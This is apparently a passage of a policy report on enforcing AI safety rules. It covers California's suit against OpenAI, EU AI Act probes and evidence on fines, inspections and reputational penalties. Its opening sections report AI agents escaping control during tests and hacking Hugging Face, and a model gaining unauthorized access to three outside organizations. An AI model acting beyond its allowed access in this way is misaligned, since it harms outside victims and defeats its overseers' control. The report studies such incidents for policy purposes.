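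Bonta may have another legal basis for acting against OpenAI. He was one of the officials who approved its restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that required security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A specific promise to a regulator is usually easier to enforce than a general ban on unfair conduct, though much depends on how the promise is worded.

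In Europe, legal experts questioned in October whether the AI Act applied to OpenAI's incident and a similar one at Anthropic, because both happened during tests and the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans had told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, which does not describe an escape well.

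Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. This doesn't settle whether the exemption applies, because a cautious company might report an incident it considers exempt. If the exemption applies, the Act gives companies little reason to postpone a dangerous internal test. A company that sells an undertested model in Europe could not claim the exemption.

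### Who finds out?

According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Victims are useful witnesses because they have their own records and a reason to complain. But they have to notice the harm and trace it to an AI company. A platform with skilled engineers can do this more easily than a small business. If a company skips a safety test, there is no victim to report it until something goes wrong.

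When violations have no victims, authorities depend mostly on companies to report them. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report only has to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can also report incidents, but outsiders rarely see what happens inside a laboratory.

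The developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and the state may never hear of incidents it rules out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to increase its capacity to verify what companies report.

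Many incidents can stay hidden from the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, or about a third. Many of the others may have been minor, and a loss of control is not necessarily a violation. Still, the full count emerged only because an incident with an outside victim had already prompted an investigation.

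Employees can reveal what a company doesn't disclose. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who hears that the company skipped a test may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, so the gap matters most for dangers that don't break any rule. Even employees protected from retaliation may risk their company shares or career by speaking up.

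Auditors can look for problems before anyone is hurt if the company lets them see the right records. OpenAI allowed two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the July incident. Mission Local reported that their inquiry covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report therefore contained much about the agents but little about the company's conduct, which a prosecutor would need to prove. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but they will help only if the auditors get wider access.

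### Do the authorities have enough staff and evidence?

California moved quickly, suing OpenAI less than four months after the company announced the incident. Attorney General Bonta's office had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). The complaint lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta. A state can assign that many people to its most prominent AI case, but it probably can't do the same for every late safety report.

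The state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the inquiry by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, the state filed its case without much of the evidence it wanted, but it can now ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and can question employees under oath.

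The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had to rely on goodwill until its powers took effect. In March 2026 an official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, even through the summary of training data that the AI Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported that more than 30 companies received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

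In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI about that summer's incident involving Hugging Face, and asked Anthropic about one in which a model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

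After four months, the AI Office's only public actions have been to ask questions. That is not surprising, because even a well-staffed regulator needs time to read the answers. Staffing may become the main constraint. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 people, who also work on research, innovation and international policy. If all 125 had worked only on overseeing 30 companies, each company would have had about four officials assigned to it, fewer than the number of lawyers a frontier developer can hire for a single case.

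Having several authorities makes up for some of these weaknesses. If three governments each had an independent one-in-seven chance of punishing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.37$$

A violation that stays hidden from regulators in California probably stays hidden from those in Brussels too, so the chances are not independent, and the true figure lies between 14 and 37 percent. Having more authorities helps most once a violation is public, because one government may have a suitable law or available investigators that another lacks.

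### Proof and appeal

The laws California chose made its case easier to bring but may have made it harder to win. An SB 53 case over a missed report would depend mostly on whether the incident had to be reported and whether the company reported it in time. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead people. To prove public nuisance, it has to persuade a court that risky tests on private computers substantially and unreasonably interfered with public rights. Courts have had little opportunity to apply public nuisance law to AI.

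OpenAI's remark about "every major AI lab" could help either side. If all the leading companies lost control of agents, OpenAI can argue that it met the industry standard. California can answer that a common problem is foreseeable, so the company should have contained its tests.

Appeals take years and can reduce or overturn a penalty. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its mesh implants in 2016, and a 2022 appeals court ruling left about 88 percent of the original penalty in place. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position, but an EU court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct in 2023. Google lost its final appeal against a €2.4 billion competition fine in 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it.

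Many cases settle before a court rules. A company facing a $420 million fine, with a 70 percent chance of losing at trial and an 85 percent chance of losing the appeal, should be willing to pay up to about $250 million to settle. If the authority is short of lawyers, it may accept much less, which lowers the expected penalty.

### Larger penalties can make violations harder to find

A company can lower the chance that a violation is discovered, and a larger fine gives it more reason to do so, but the calculations so far treat that chance as fixed.

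In the early-release example, the company faces a $420 million fine and a one-in-seven chance of paying it. The expected fine is therefore $60 million, which equals the gain from releasing early. If the company can spend $30 million on secrecy to cut the chance of discovery from 50 to 10 percent, its chance of paying the fine falls to 1 in 35 and the expected fine to $12 million. Secrecy and the expected fine together cost $42 million, less than the $60 million gain, so the company releases early.

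Doubling the fine to $840 million would not deter a company that can hide a violation this well. With secrecy, the expected fine would be $24 million and the total cost $54 million, still less than the gain. The fine would have to exceed $1.05 billion to deter the company.

A company can conceal violations without destroying evidence by keeping fewer records, defining an incident narrowly, or telling its staff to discuss safety problems only with lawyers. It can also avoid discovering incidents in the first place. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that barely monitors its agents has less to report than one that watches them closely. A duty to monitor would close that gap, and OpenAI's proposal to California includes one for models in training or evaluation.

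### Smaller penalties for companies that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging violators who report themselves slightly less than the expected fine for staying silent. Suppose the fine for releasing a system early is $490 million and the probability of sanction is one in seven, so staying silent costs $70 million on average. If the penalty for self-reporting is fixed at $69 million, a company that has already broken the rule does better to confess. A company that is still deciding, and would gain $60 million from an early release, does better to wait because even the lower penalty exceeds its gain.

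Letting companies report their own violations in exchange for a smaller fine hardly changes deterrence, but the authority no longer has to find and investigate the companies that confess, and it can spend that time on those that don't. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they exchange a small chance of a very large fine for a certain, moderate one. For AI, the greatest advantage may be speed, because a regulator that hears of a dangerous failure within days can warn other developers before the same thing happens to them.

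The discount must not be too generous. If confession cost only $10 million, the company could release early, report itself the next morning and keep $50 million. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that promptly discloses and corrects a violation can escape the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense, but the agency may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. To qualify, the company must also come forward before the government or an outsider would have found the violation.

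A single discount works less well when some violations are much easier to hide than others. If reporting reduced the penalty to $69 million, a company would report an incident with a 50 percent chance of punishment, because staying silent would cost it $245 million on average. It would not report one with a 2 percent chance, because silence would cost only about $10 million. The authority would mostly receive reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which a victim had already noticed, and few reports of incidents that only the company knew about. To get companies to report those, it would need to offer a larger discount for violations it was unlikely to find, or improve its chances of finding them through protected whistleblowers and auditors with full access.

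SB 53 has part of such a system. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymous yearly totals, so a company risks less embarrassment by reporting. But the law doesn't set lower fines for companies that come forward, and it doesn't stop the state from using other laws against them. The complaint against OpenAI relies on both the 80 incidents the company allegedly admitted and the details it allegedly withheld. Another developer's lawyers could read it as a warning against either admitting anything or holding anything back. California could make the second reading more persuasive by seeking lower penalties when a company has disclosed its failures early and in full.

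## What have fines and inspections done in other industries?

American paper mills have to report their own water pollution every month, including any that violates their permits. These reports let researchers study what the industry does after a regulator punishes one mill, which is much harder when violations stay hidden.

### A fine for one mill changes the others

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions between 1988 and 1996. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the next year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the effect on the other mills shrank to about 27 percent.

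Shimshack and Ward argue that mills learn how strict their regulator is from what happens to their neighbors. In terms of Becker's model, a fine for one mill makes all the others think they are more likely to be punished, even though the law hasn't changed. Formal warnings and orders that carried no financial penalty had no detectable effect.

The mills might have lied in their reports, especially after a fine. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. Employees can go to prison for falsifying reports, whereas the company pays the fines for pollution, so employees had good reason to be honest.

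The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The sample contains only 24 fines, from eight jurisdictions. The average jurisdiction recorded about two violations a year, so a two-thirds cut meant one or two fewer violations a year. A regulator that issues a fine may also be getting stricter in other ways, and violations might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad spell. The model adjusts for differences between states, years and mills, but it can't fully rule out either possibility.

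*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews the evidence on pollution and similarly concludes that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. The effect on emissions matters because a company could otherwise satisfy a regulator just by improving its paperwork. The review isn't fully independent of the paper-mill study, since Shimshack worked on both.

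The cleanest evidence on inspections comes from California, whose workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared these workplaces with similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. It found that inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were already improving faster than the rest.

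### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label a plant a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and higher fines until it fixes the problem. An oil refinery in Texas got the label in 2011, after pressure from a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year it had a smaller release, similar to several before 2011, and was fined twice as much as it had been for those. The refinery lost the label in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control.

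Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system using records of nearly all plants in heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. They inferred how much plants wanted to avoid each kind of treatment from the circumstances in which they invested in cleaner equipment. The label alone was as unwelcome to the average plant as a quarterly fine of $10,900, perhaps because it damaged relations with the surrounding community.

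Researchers simulated a system in which the EPA fined repeat offenders no more than other violators. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage rose by 164 percent. To keep the damage at its original level, the EPA would have had to raise fines by 519 percent.

Escalation saves money because regulators don't know what compliance costs each plant. A plant that can fix its problem cheaply does so before the heavy fines begin, so the regulator needs to use them only on the few that hold out. Regulators also have reason to prefer escalation because fines bring complaints from communities, industry and politicians, as Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out. But Blundell and colleagues found that making fines rise more steeply than they already did would hardly have changed pollution.

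The 164 percent estimate depends on the model, because nobody has observed the EPA without escalation. The model assumes that managers look years ahead and correctly predict how the regulator will treat them. Managers who think only about the current quarter would respond less to the threat of higher fines later.

### Europe's large fines for websites

The average fine in the paper-mill study was $48,000. The closest precedent for the EU AI Act's percentage fines is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Its maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

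Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites through 2018, the year the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. They counted the outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Most of these vendors handle personal data. A week after the law took effect, sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. By the end of the year, the total had returned to its earlier level, although sites still used 6 percent fewer advertising vendors.

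Regulators criticized the industry repeatedly but didn't fine anyone in it until the end of 2020. Websites' use of vendors had been growing for more than a decade and might have grown further without the law, so the growth doesn't show that websites stopped taking the threat seriously once they saw that nobody was enforcing it. Johnson and colleagues couldn't test that explanation because they had no group of unaffected websites for comparison.

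Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with a large share, which suggests that the design of the fine mattered. Websites with a small share risked a fine on their entire revenue for the sake of a small part of it, so caution made sense. By the same reasoning, the AI Act's fines might make a company with few European customers more careful, or lead it to keep its product out of Europe.

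Some websites changed their cookie banners in response to fines. In December 2021, French regulators decided to fine Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making tracking cookies easier to accept than to refuse. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to see which sites offered a button to reject cookies. In March 2022, 16 percent more French sites had one, and a further 22 percent added one by September. Neither the recommendations the French regulator published in January 2020 nor the end of its grace period in March 2021 had a similar effect.

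The two fines seem to have changed the behavior of many companies that weren't fined, much as in the paper mill case. But Google announced in April 2022 that it would redesign its banner, and some sites may have copied Google rather than acted out of fear of the regulator. Vincent Toubiana, who co-wrote the study, also works for the regulator that imposed the fines.

Across 23 countries, those whose regulators had brought more cases had a higher share of sites with a reject button (a correlation of 0.42), but published guidance had a stronger association (0.62). With so few countries, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. Denmark had the highest share, 61 percent in 2024, and no recorded fines. Guidance and fines may also depend on each other, because French websites already knew what the regulator wanted when it fined Google.

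Across Europe, the share of cookie banners with a reject button rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. The archives used for these figures missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact level. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) examined a different sample and found that about 61 percent of EU sites' banners had both accept and reject buttons on the first page. Even by the higher figure, a large minority of sites made refusing harder than accepting six years after GDPR took effect.

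The result probably most relevant to AI comes from Johnson and colleagues, who judged that strict compliance would have cost websites a great deal even compared with the maximum fine, partly because advertisements sell for about half as much without cookies. A maximum fine of 4 percent gave sites little reason to comply when few expected to pay it.

### Larger fines, more inspections, or both?

Research only partly supports many policy writers' preference for more certain penalties over larger ones. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, earlier studies of real offenders mostly found that the probability of punishment had a stronger effect than its severity, while laboratory experiments found the opposite. Several studies of regulation had measured both effects, but none had formally compared them.

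In the paper-mill results, the certainty of a fine seems to matter more than its size. A fine of any size cut violations by more than 60 percent, while doubling the fine would have cut them by only about 7 percent. However, part of this pattern comes from Shimshack and Ward's use of the logarithm of the fine, which makes the step from no fine to a $500 fine larger than the step from $500 to $48,000. They also cite a study by Sarah Stafford in which violations of hazardous waste rules fell after the maximum penalty rose, so size does seem to matter.

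An inspection makes punishment more likely only if the regulator acts on what the inspector finds. The mills already reported their own violations, and regulators inspected each mill about once a year but issued only 24 fines for 423 violations. Most violations went unpunished because regulators chose not to act on them, which explains why an extra fine did much more to deter violations than an extra inspection.

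In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator usually inspected mainly the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, and the researchers estimated that these usual inspections achieved three times as much as the same number of random ones.

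No monthly report would show the authorities that a frontier developer had skipped a test, so they could learn of it only from an inspection. More inspections would therefore probably achieve more in AI than they did at paper mills, as long as inspectors know what to look for and someone acts on their findings.

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined results from 58 studies on corporate crime. Laws and punishments used alone had no significant effect on companies, while regulatory policy, which includes inspections, sometimes did. Only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

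*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the review, gives the underlying numbers. The table shows some of its averages for companies. A positive correlation means that more enforcement went with less crime.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
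| Combined measures | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Combined measures come out ahead, but the intervals for combined measures and punishment alone overlap almost completely. A correlation of 0.11 is also weak, accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. (Eight other studies of regulatory policy, which compared groups of companies, found a large deterrent effect, so the negative figure in the table isn't the whole story either.)

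Most of these studies compared companies at a single point in time, which can make enforcement look useless even when it works, because regulators inspect and punish the worst offenders most. In the paper-mill data, inspections seemed to be associated with more violations until Shimshack and Ward corrected for this. After the correction, inspections were associated with fewer violations.

The reviews also average together results on price-fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) later used their own review to show how hard it is to average results when researchers disagree about what corporate crime is. It is plausible that inspections and fines depend on each other to work, but the case for combining them remains unproven, and six studies are too few to show how much using both adds.

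### Why companies comply when fines are rare

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that most American plants seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators inspected them infrequently, seldom fined the violators they caught, and imposed only small fines when they did. Researchers call this the Harrington paradox, and it challenges the claim that regulation works only when breaking a rule costs more than following it.

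The paper mills had 423 violations and received 24 fines, which averaged out to about $2,700 per violation. Yet they met their limits in almost 99 percent of monthly readings.

Harrington's explanation was that regulators watch past offenders more closely. Suppose a plant would save $10,000 by breaking a rule and faces a 0.2 chance of a $20,000 fine. The expected fine is $4,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. Now suppose getting caught also puts the plant on a watch list for two years. If that costs what Blundell and colleagues estimated for high priority violators, the plant loses a further $87,200 when caught, and the expected penalty rises to about $21,400. Complying is now the cheaper choice, though someone who looked only at fines would think it was against the plant's interest.

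In Harrington's original model, being on the list hurts a plant only through stricter treatment, and a plant may comply just long enough to get off it. The model predicts more compliance than the fines alone would produce, but not 99 percent. Its prediction comes much closer to that figure if plants also dislike being on the list itself, as the Clean Air Act estimates suggest.

Fines can be a misleading measure of the full penalty for other reasons too. A violator may have to pay lawyers, explain itself to neighbors and deal with a less friendly regulator the next time it needs a permit. The expected penalty should include these consequences, which databases of fines don't record.

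Managers may also overestimate the risk of a penalty, because they hear about the fines regulators announce but not the violations regulators ignore. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American companies for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). They found that 89 percent could recall a penalty against another company, and 63 percent had done something about their own compliance after hearing of such a case. But they concluded that most of these companies already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their systems and reassured them that their competitors weren't getting away with cheating.

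A more mundane explanation is that compliance was cheap. The average mill discharged only about 35 percent of what its permit allowed. Once a company has built a treatment plant, running it properly may cost little, so a small expected fine can be enough to make the company do it. Frontier developers differ because they bear much of the cost of caution again with every model. They can reuse testing software, but each time they delay a release, they go another few months without the new product.

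Companies may also comply for reasons unrelated to penalties. Engineers and environmental managers often regard meeting the standard as part of doing their job well. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in several countries and found that community pressure and managers' attitudes helped explain how far mills went beyond the law. Belief in the law's legitimacy may matter too. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that this belief was a better predictor of whether they obeyed the law than their fear of punishment. Tyler studied individuals and everyday laws, so his result applies to a company only to the extent that its staff can influence what it does.

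Some economists doubt that there is a paradox to explain. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation: Is There Really a Paradox?* (2006), Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found in Norwegian records that minor violations, which rarely led to punishment, were common. Serious violations, which carried a credible threat of harsh penalties, were much rarer, as Becker's model predicts. The apparent paradox came partly from counting both kinds of violation together.

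The paradox is therefore weaker evidence against the word "only" than it first seems, because the expected penalty may exceed the compliance cost once we count the watch list, the legal costs and the manager's exaggerated fears. But the strong version of the claim requires that professional pride and respect for the law contribute nothing, which would be surprising.

Norms can also work against a rule. In 2019, a website owner could see that almost nobody offered a reject button on their cookie banner and that regulators had fined no one for it, so an illegal banner was normal professional practice. How seriously people take a rule depends partly on whether their competitors follow it, which makes norms least dependable when companies are racing each other.

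### How a small fine can backfire

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in Haifa, Israel, that casts doubt on small fines. They observed ten private daycare centers for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began fining parents 10 shekels per child, then worth about $3, for pickups more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at those centers roughly doubled, while it hardly changed at the other four. When the six centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

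The usual interpretation is that guilt had kept many parents punctual, but they saw the fine as a price, and $3 was a cheap way to stop feeling guilty.

How far this applies to companies is uncertain. A corporation doesn't feel guilty, and its finance department was probably comparing costs and benefits before any fine existed. But its employees do have consciences. An engineer who argues for more testing can say "this is illegal and dangerous" if the company treats the rule as a prohibition, but if the company budgets for the fine, a colleague can answer that the money has already been set aside.

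Gneezy and Rustichini offered a second explanation that fits companies better. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and the center might have refused to keep their child. From the fine, they learned that the worst consequence was a payment of $3.

This may also explain why the first fine had opposite effects on parents and paper mills. The mills had seen regulators ignore most violations, so a $48,000 fine was worse than they expected, while the parents had imagined something worse than $3. The effect of a first penalty depends on what people feared before it, and a regulator that starts with a token fine can make a vague threat less frightening.

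Suppose the European Commission's first fine on a company of Anthropic's size were $20 million, against a maximum of about $2 billion. Other companies would learn that the Commission was willing to act, but they would also learn to expect fines of about 1 percent of the maximum. Whether they became more careful would depend on which of these surprised them more. To reduce the risk that a low fine would make companies less careful, the Commission could explain why it was low and how large the fine for a second violation would be.

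The experiment covered ten daycare centers in one city and tested one very small fine. It shows that a penalty can increase the behavior it punishes, but not that this happens often. The French cookie fines and the paper-mill fines reduced the behavior they punished.

### Starting with persuasion

If companies comply for different reasons, a regulator may alienate the ones that meant to obey by treating every company as a calculating offender, but some will cheat if it trusts them all. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and become harsher only if it fails.

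They pictured the options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator explains the rule and asks the company to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. At the top, the regulator suspends the company's license and finally revokes it. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid make the mild measures at the base effective. A company is more likely to comply with a polite request if the official making it can close its factory. They also argued that regulators need several steps in between. If the only alternative to a warning letter is to shut down a major company, companies know that the regulator will probably keep sending letters.

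Some evidence fits this approach. Simpson and colleagues noted that their result for combined measures was consistent with the pyramid, and the Clean Air Act's system of escalating penalties seems to reduce pollution with relatively few large fines. But neither directly tests the whole design. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the later review while acknowledging limits in the studies behind most of its tests.

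The paper-mill study shows that warnings are weak when escalation is unlikely. Formal warnings had no detectable effect, but regulators followed few violations with a fine, so a mill had little reason to treat a warning as the first step toward one. The study doesn't contradict the case for persuasion, because it doesn't show what warnings would achieve if companies expected escalation.

A common objection to responsive regulation is that it invites capture, in which a regulator starts serving the industry it is supposed to control. Persuasion requires frequent private meetings, and officials who depend on a company for information may start to see its problems as the company does. Some will hope to work there later. Officials also have discretion over when to escalate, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are being patient or have given in. A fixed fine for every violation is cruder,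 but outsiders can easily see when a regulator fails to impose it.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue when the regulator won't act. The groups could then see when an official was lazy or compromised.

This safeguard would be difficult to apply to frontier models. The details that show whether a company's precautions are adequate may also help someone steal or misuse the model, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep them from outsiders, though secrecy also shields the companies from scrutiny. A few cleared experts could replace the public interest groups, but many people with the right skills already work for the companies or hope to. The risk of capture therefore seems greater in AI than in most of the industries Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

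Persuasion also takes time. It suits a nursing home that can correct a problem before the inspector returns, because the regulator risks little by being patient once. If an AI model might cause a disaster on release, a single failure of persuasion could be enough to let that happen. Starting with persuasion is a presumption in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, so a regulator could reasonably start with a harsher measure when the danger is grave.

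### What carries over to frontier developers

A fine against one frontier developer could deter the others, even though there are few of them. The paper-mill regulators each supervised only about nine mills, and a fine against one still changed how the others behaved. Frontier developers employ more lawyers than paper mills and follow each other's legal troubles closely, so news of a penalty would reach all of them within hours. A company might still decide that a rival's case was different from its own, which is easier when the rules concern complicated safety judgments than when they limit kilograms of pollution.

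The average paper-mill fine would be trivial for Anthropic, which would earn that much in about 22 seconds at its third-quarter rate. A strong record of enforcement can't make up for a penalty that small. The French cookie fines are a better guide because they reached hundreds of millions of euros. But even those were small for Google, and they punished a design that Google could change without withdrawing a product.

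A more serious difference is that AI development moves faster. The Texas refinery spent about two years under closer scrutiny, which is reasonable for a plant that will run for decades, but a frontier developer can release several models in that time. For penalties to rise with repeat offenses, they would have to rise from one release to the next, and the regulator would have to decide the first case before the second release. The deterrent effect at paper mills also faded by more than half in its second year. An authority that punished one AI company every five years would therefore have little reputation for enforcement during most of that period.

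These studies were also possible only because violations were frequent and measurable. Shimshack and Ward could count 423 of them because each permit set a numerical limit and each mill measured its discharge against it. There is no comparable number for judging whether an AI model has been tested adequately. Until regulators agree on one, or at least on a list of required tests, they will find it harder to enforce the rules and nearly impossible to learn whether enforcement is working.

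Even a penalty system as effective as the one for paper mills would leave some violations. Cutting violations by two-thirds is a great success when a river can recover from an occasional bad month. But if frontier developers would otherwise make six dangerous releases in a decade, the same reduction would still leave two.

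## Does damage to reputation deter more than the fine?

For American plants, the "high priority violator" label was a penalty in itself. Companies that deceive investors or mistreat customers lose, on average, several times as much from lost trust as they pay in legal penalties. When the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company, it loses little or nothing in the market beyond those penalties.

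### Estimating the loss from share prices

Economists estimate reputational loss from share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. When news of misconduct breaks, investors mark the company down for the fine, any damages, the cost of repairing the problem, and the business they think it will lose. Researchers subtract the legal and repair costs and treat the rest as lost reputation:

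$$L = \text{fall in market value} - \text{fine} - \text{damages} - \text{repairs}$$

Suppose a company worth $100 billion loses 3 percent of its market value on the day a regulator announces a penalty, while the whole market falls by 1 percent. If the company's shares normally move in step with the market, the other 2 percent, or $2 billion, is due to the news. The company has to pay a $300 million fine and $200 million in damages, and repairs will cost $300 million. The remaining $1.2 billion is the reputational loss, which is four times the fine.

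The remainder also contains anything the researchers failed to subtract. If the misconduct was profitable, part of the fall in the company's market value may be income it loses by stopping. If the company falsified its accounts, the researchers must also subtract the amount by which it was overvalued. If a company worth $150 million had made itself look worth $165 million, the first $15 million of the fall only corrects the overvaluation.

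### Why the victim's identity matters

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38 percent of their market value, and $152.5 billion in total. Legal penalties accounted for about 9 percent of that total, and the correction of share prices inflated by the false accounts for about 25 percent. The remaining two-thirds, roughly 7.5 times the legal penalties, came from damage to reputation.

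A few very large companies dominate the total, so the average loss was $397 million but the median was only $21 million. Many of the companies were already in trouble, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. About a third of the original group filed for bankruptcy, and the companies that survived still lost 34 percent of their value.

The way British financial regulators announced penalties allowed a cleaner test. Until 2011 they normally said nothing about a case until they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found 40 such announcements with no earlier leak and no other news that could have affected investors' reaction. They separated cases that harmed a company's own customers or investors, such as selling unsuitable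 mortgage products, from cases that harmed outsiders, such as weak controls on money laundering.

| Average, as a share of market value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Outsiders harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none detected |

Companies that harmed customers or investors lost more than seven times what they had to pay. Those that harmed outsiders paid larger fines relative to their size and had no measurable loss beyond those fines. With only 14 cases, the study can't rule out a loss of about 1 percent, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

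Research on pollution supports the same conclusion with a much larger sample. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) concluded that most of the punishment comes from legal penalties rather than lost reputation. According to Mirova's summary of the study, it covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when newspapers first reported an allegation and 1.58 percent when they reported formal charges. In the 148 cases with a known fine, legal costs were large enough to account for the fall, and the loss from reputation was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

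Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational loss. The earlier data end before social media and before many investors began asking about the environment, changes that might have led the market to punish polluters more. Fines in the newer cases were larger in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value.

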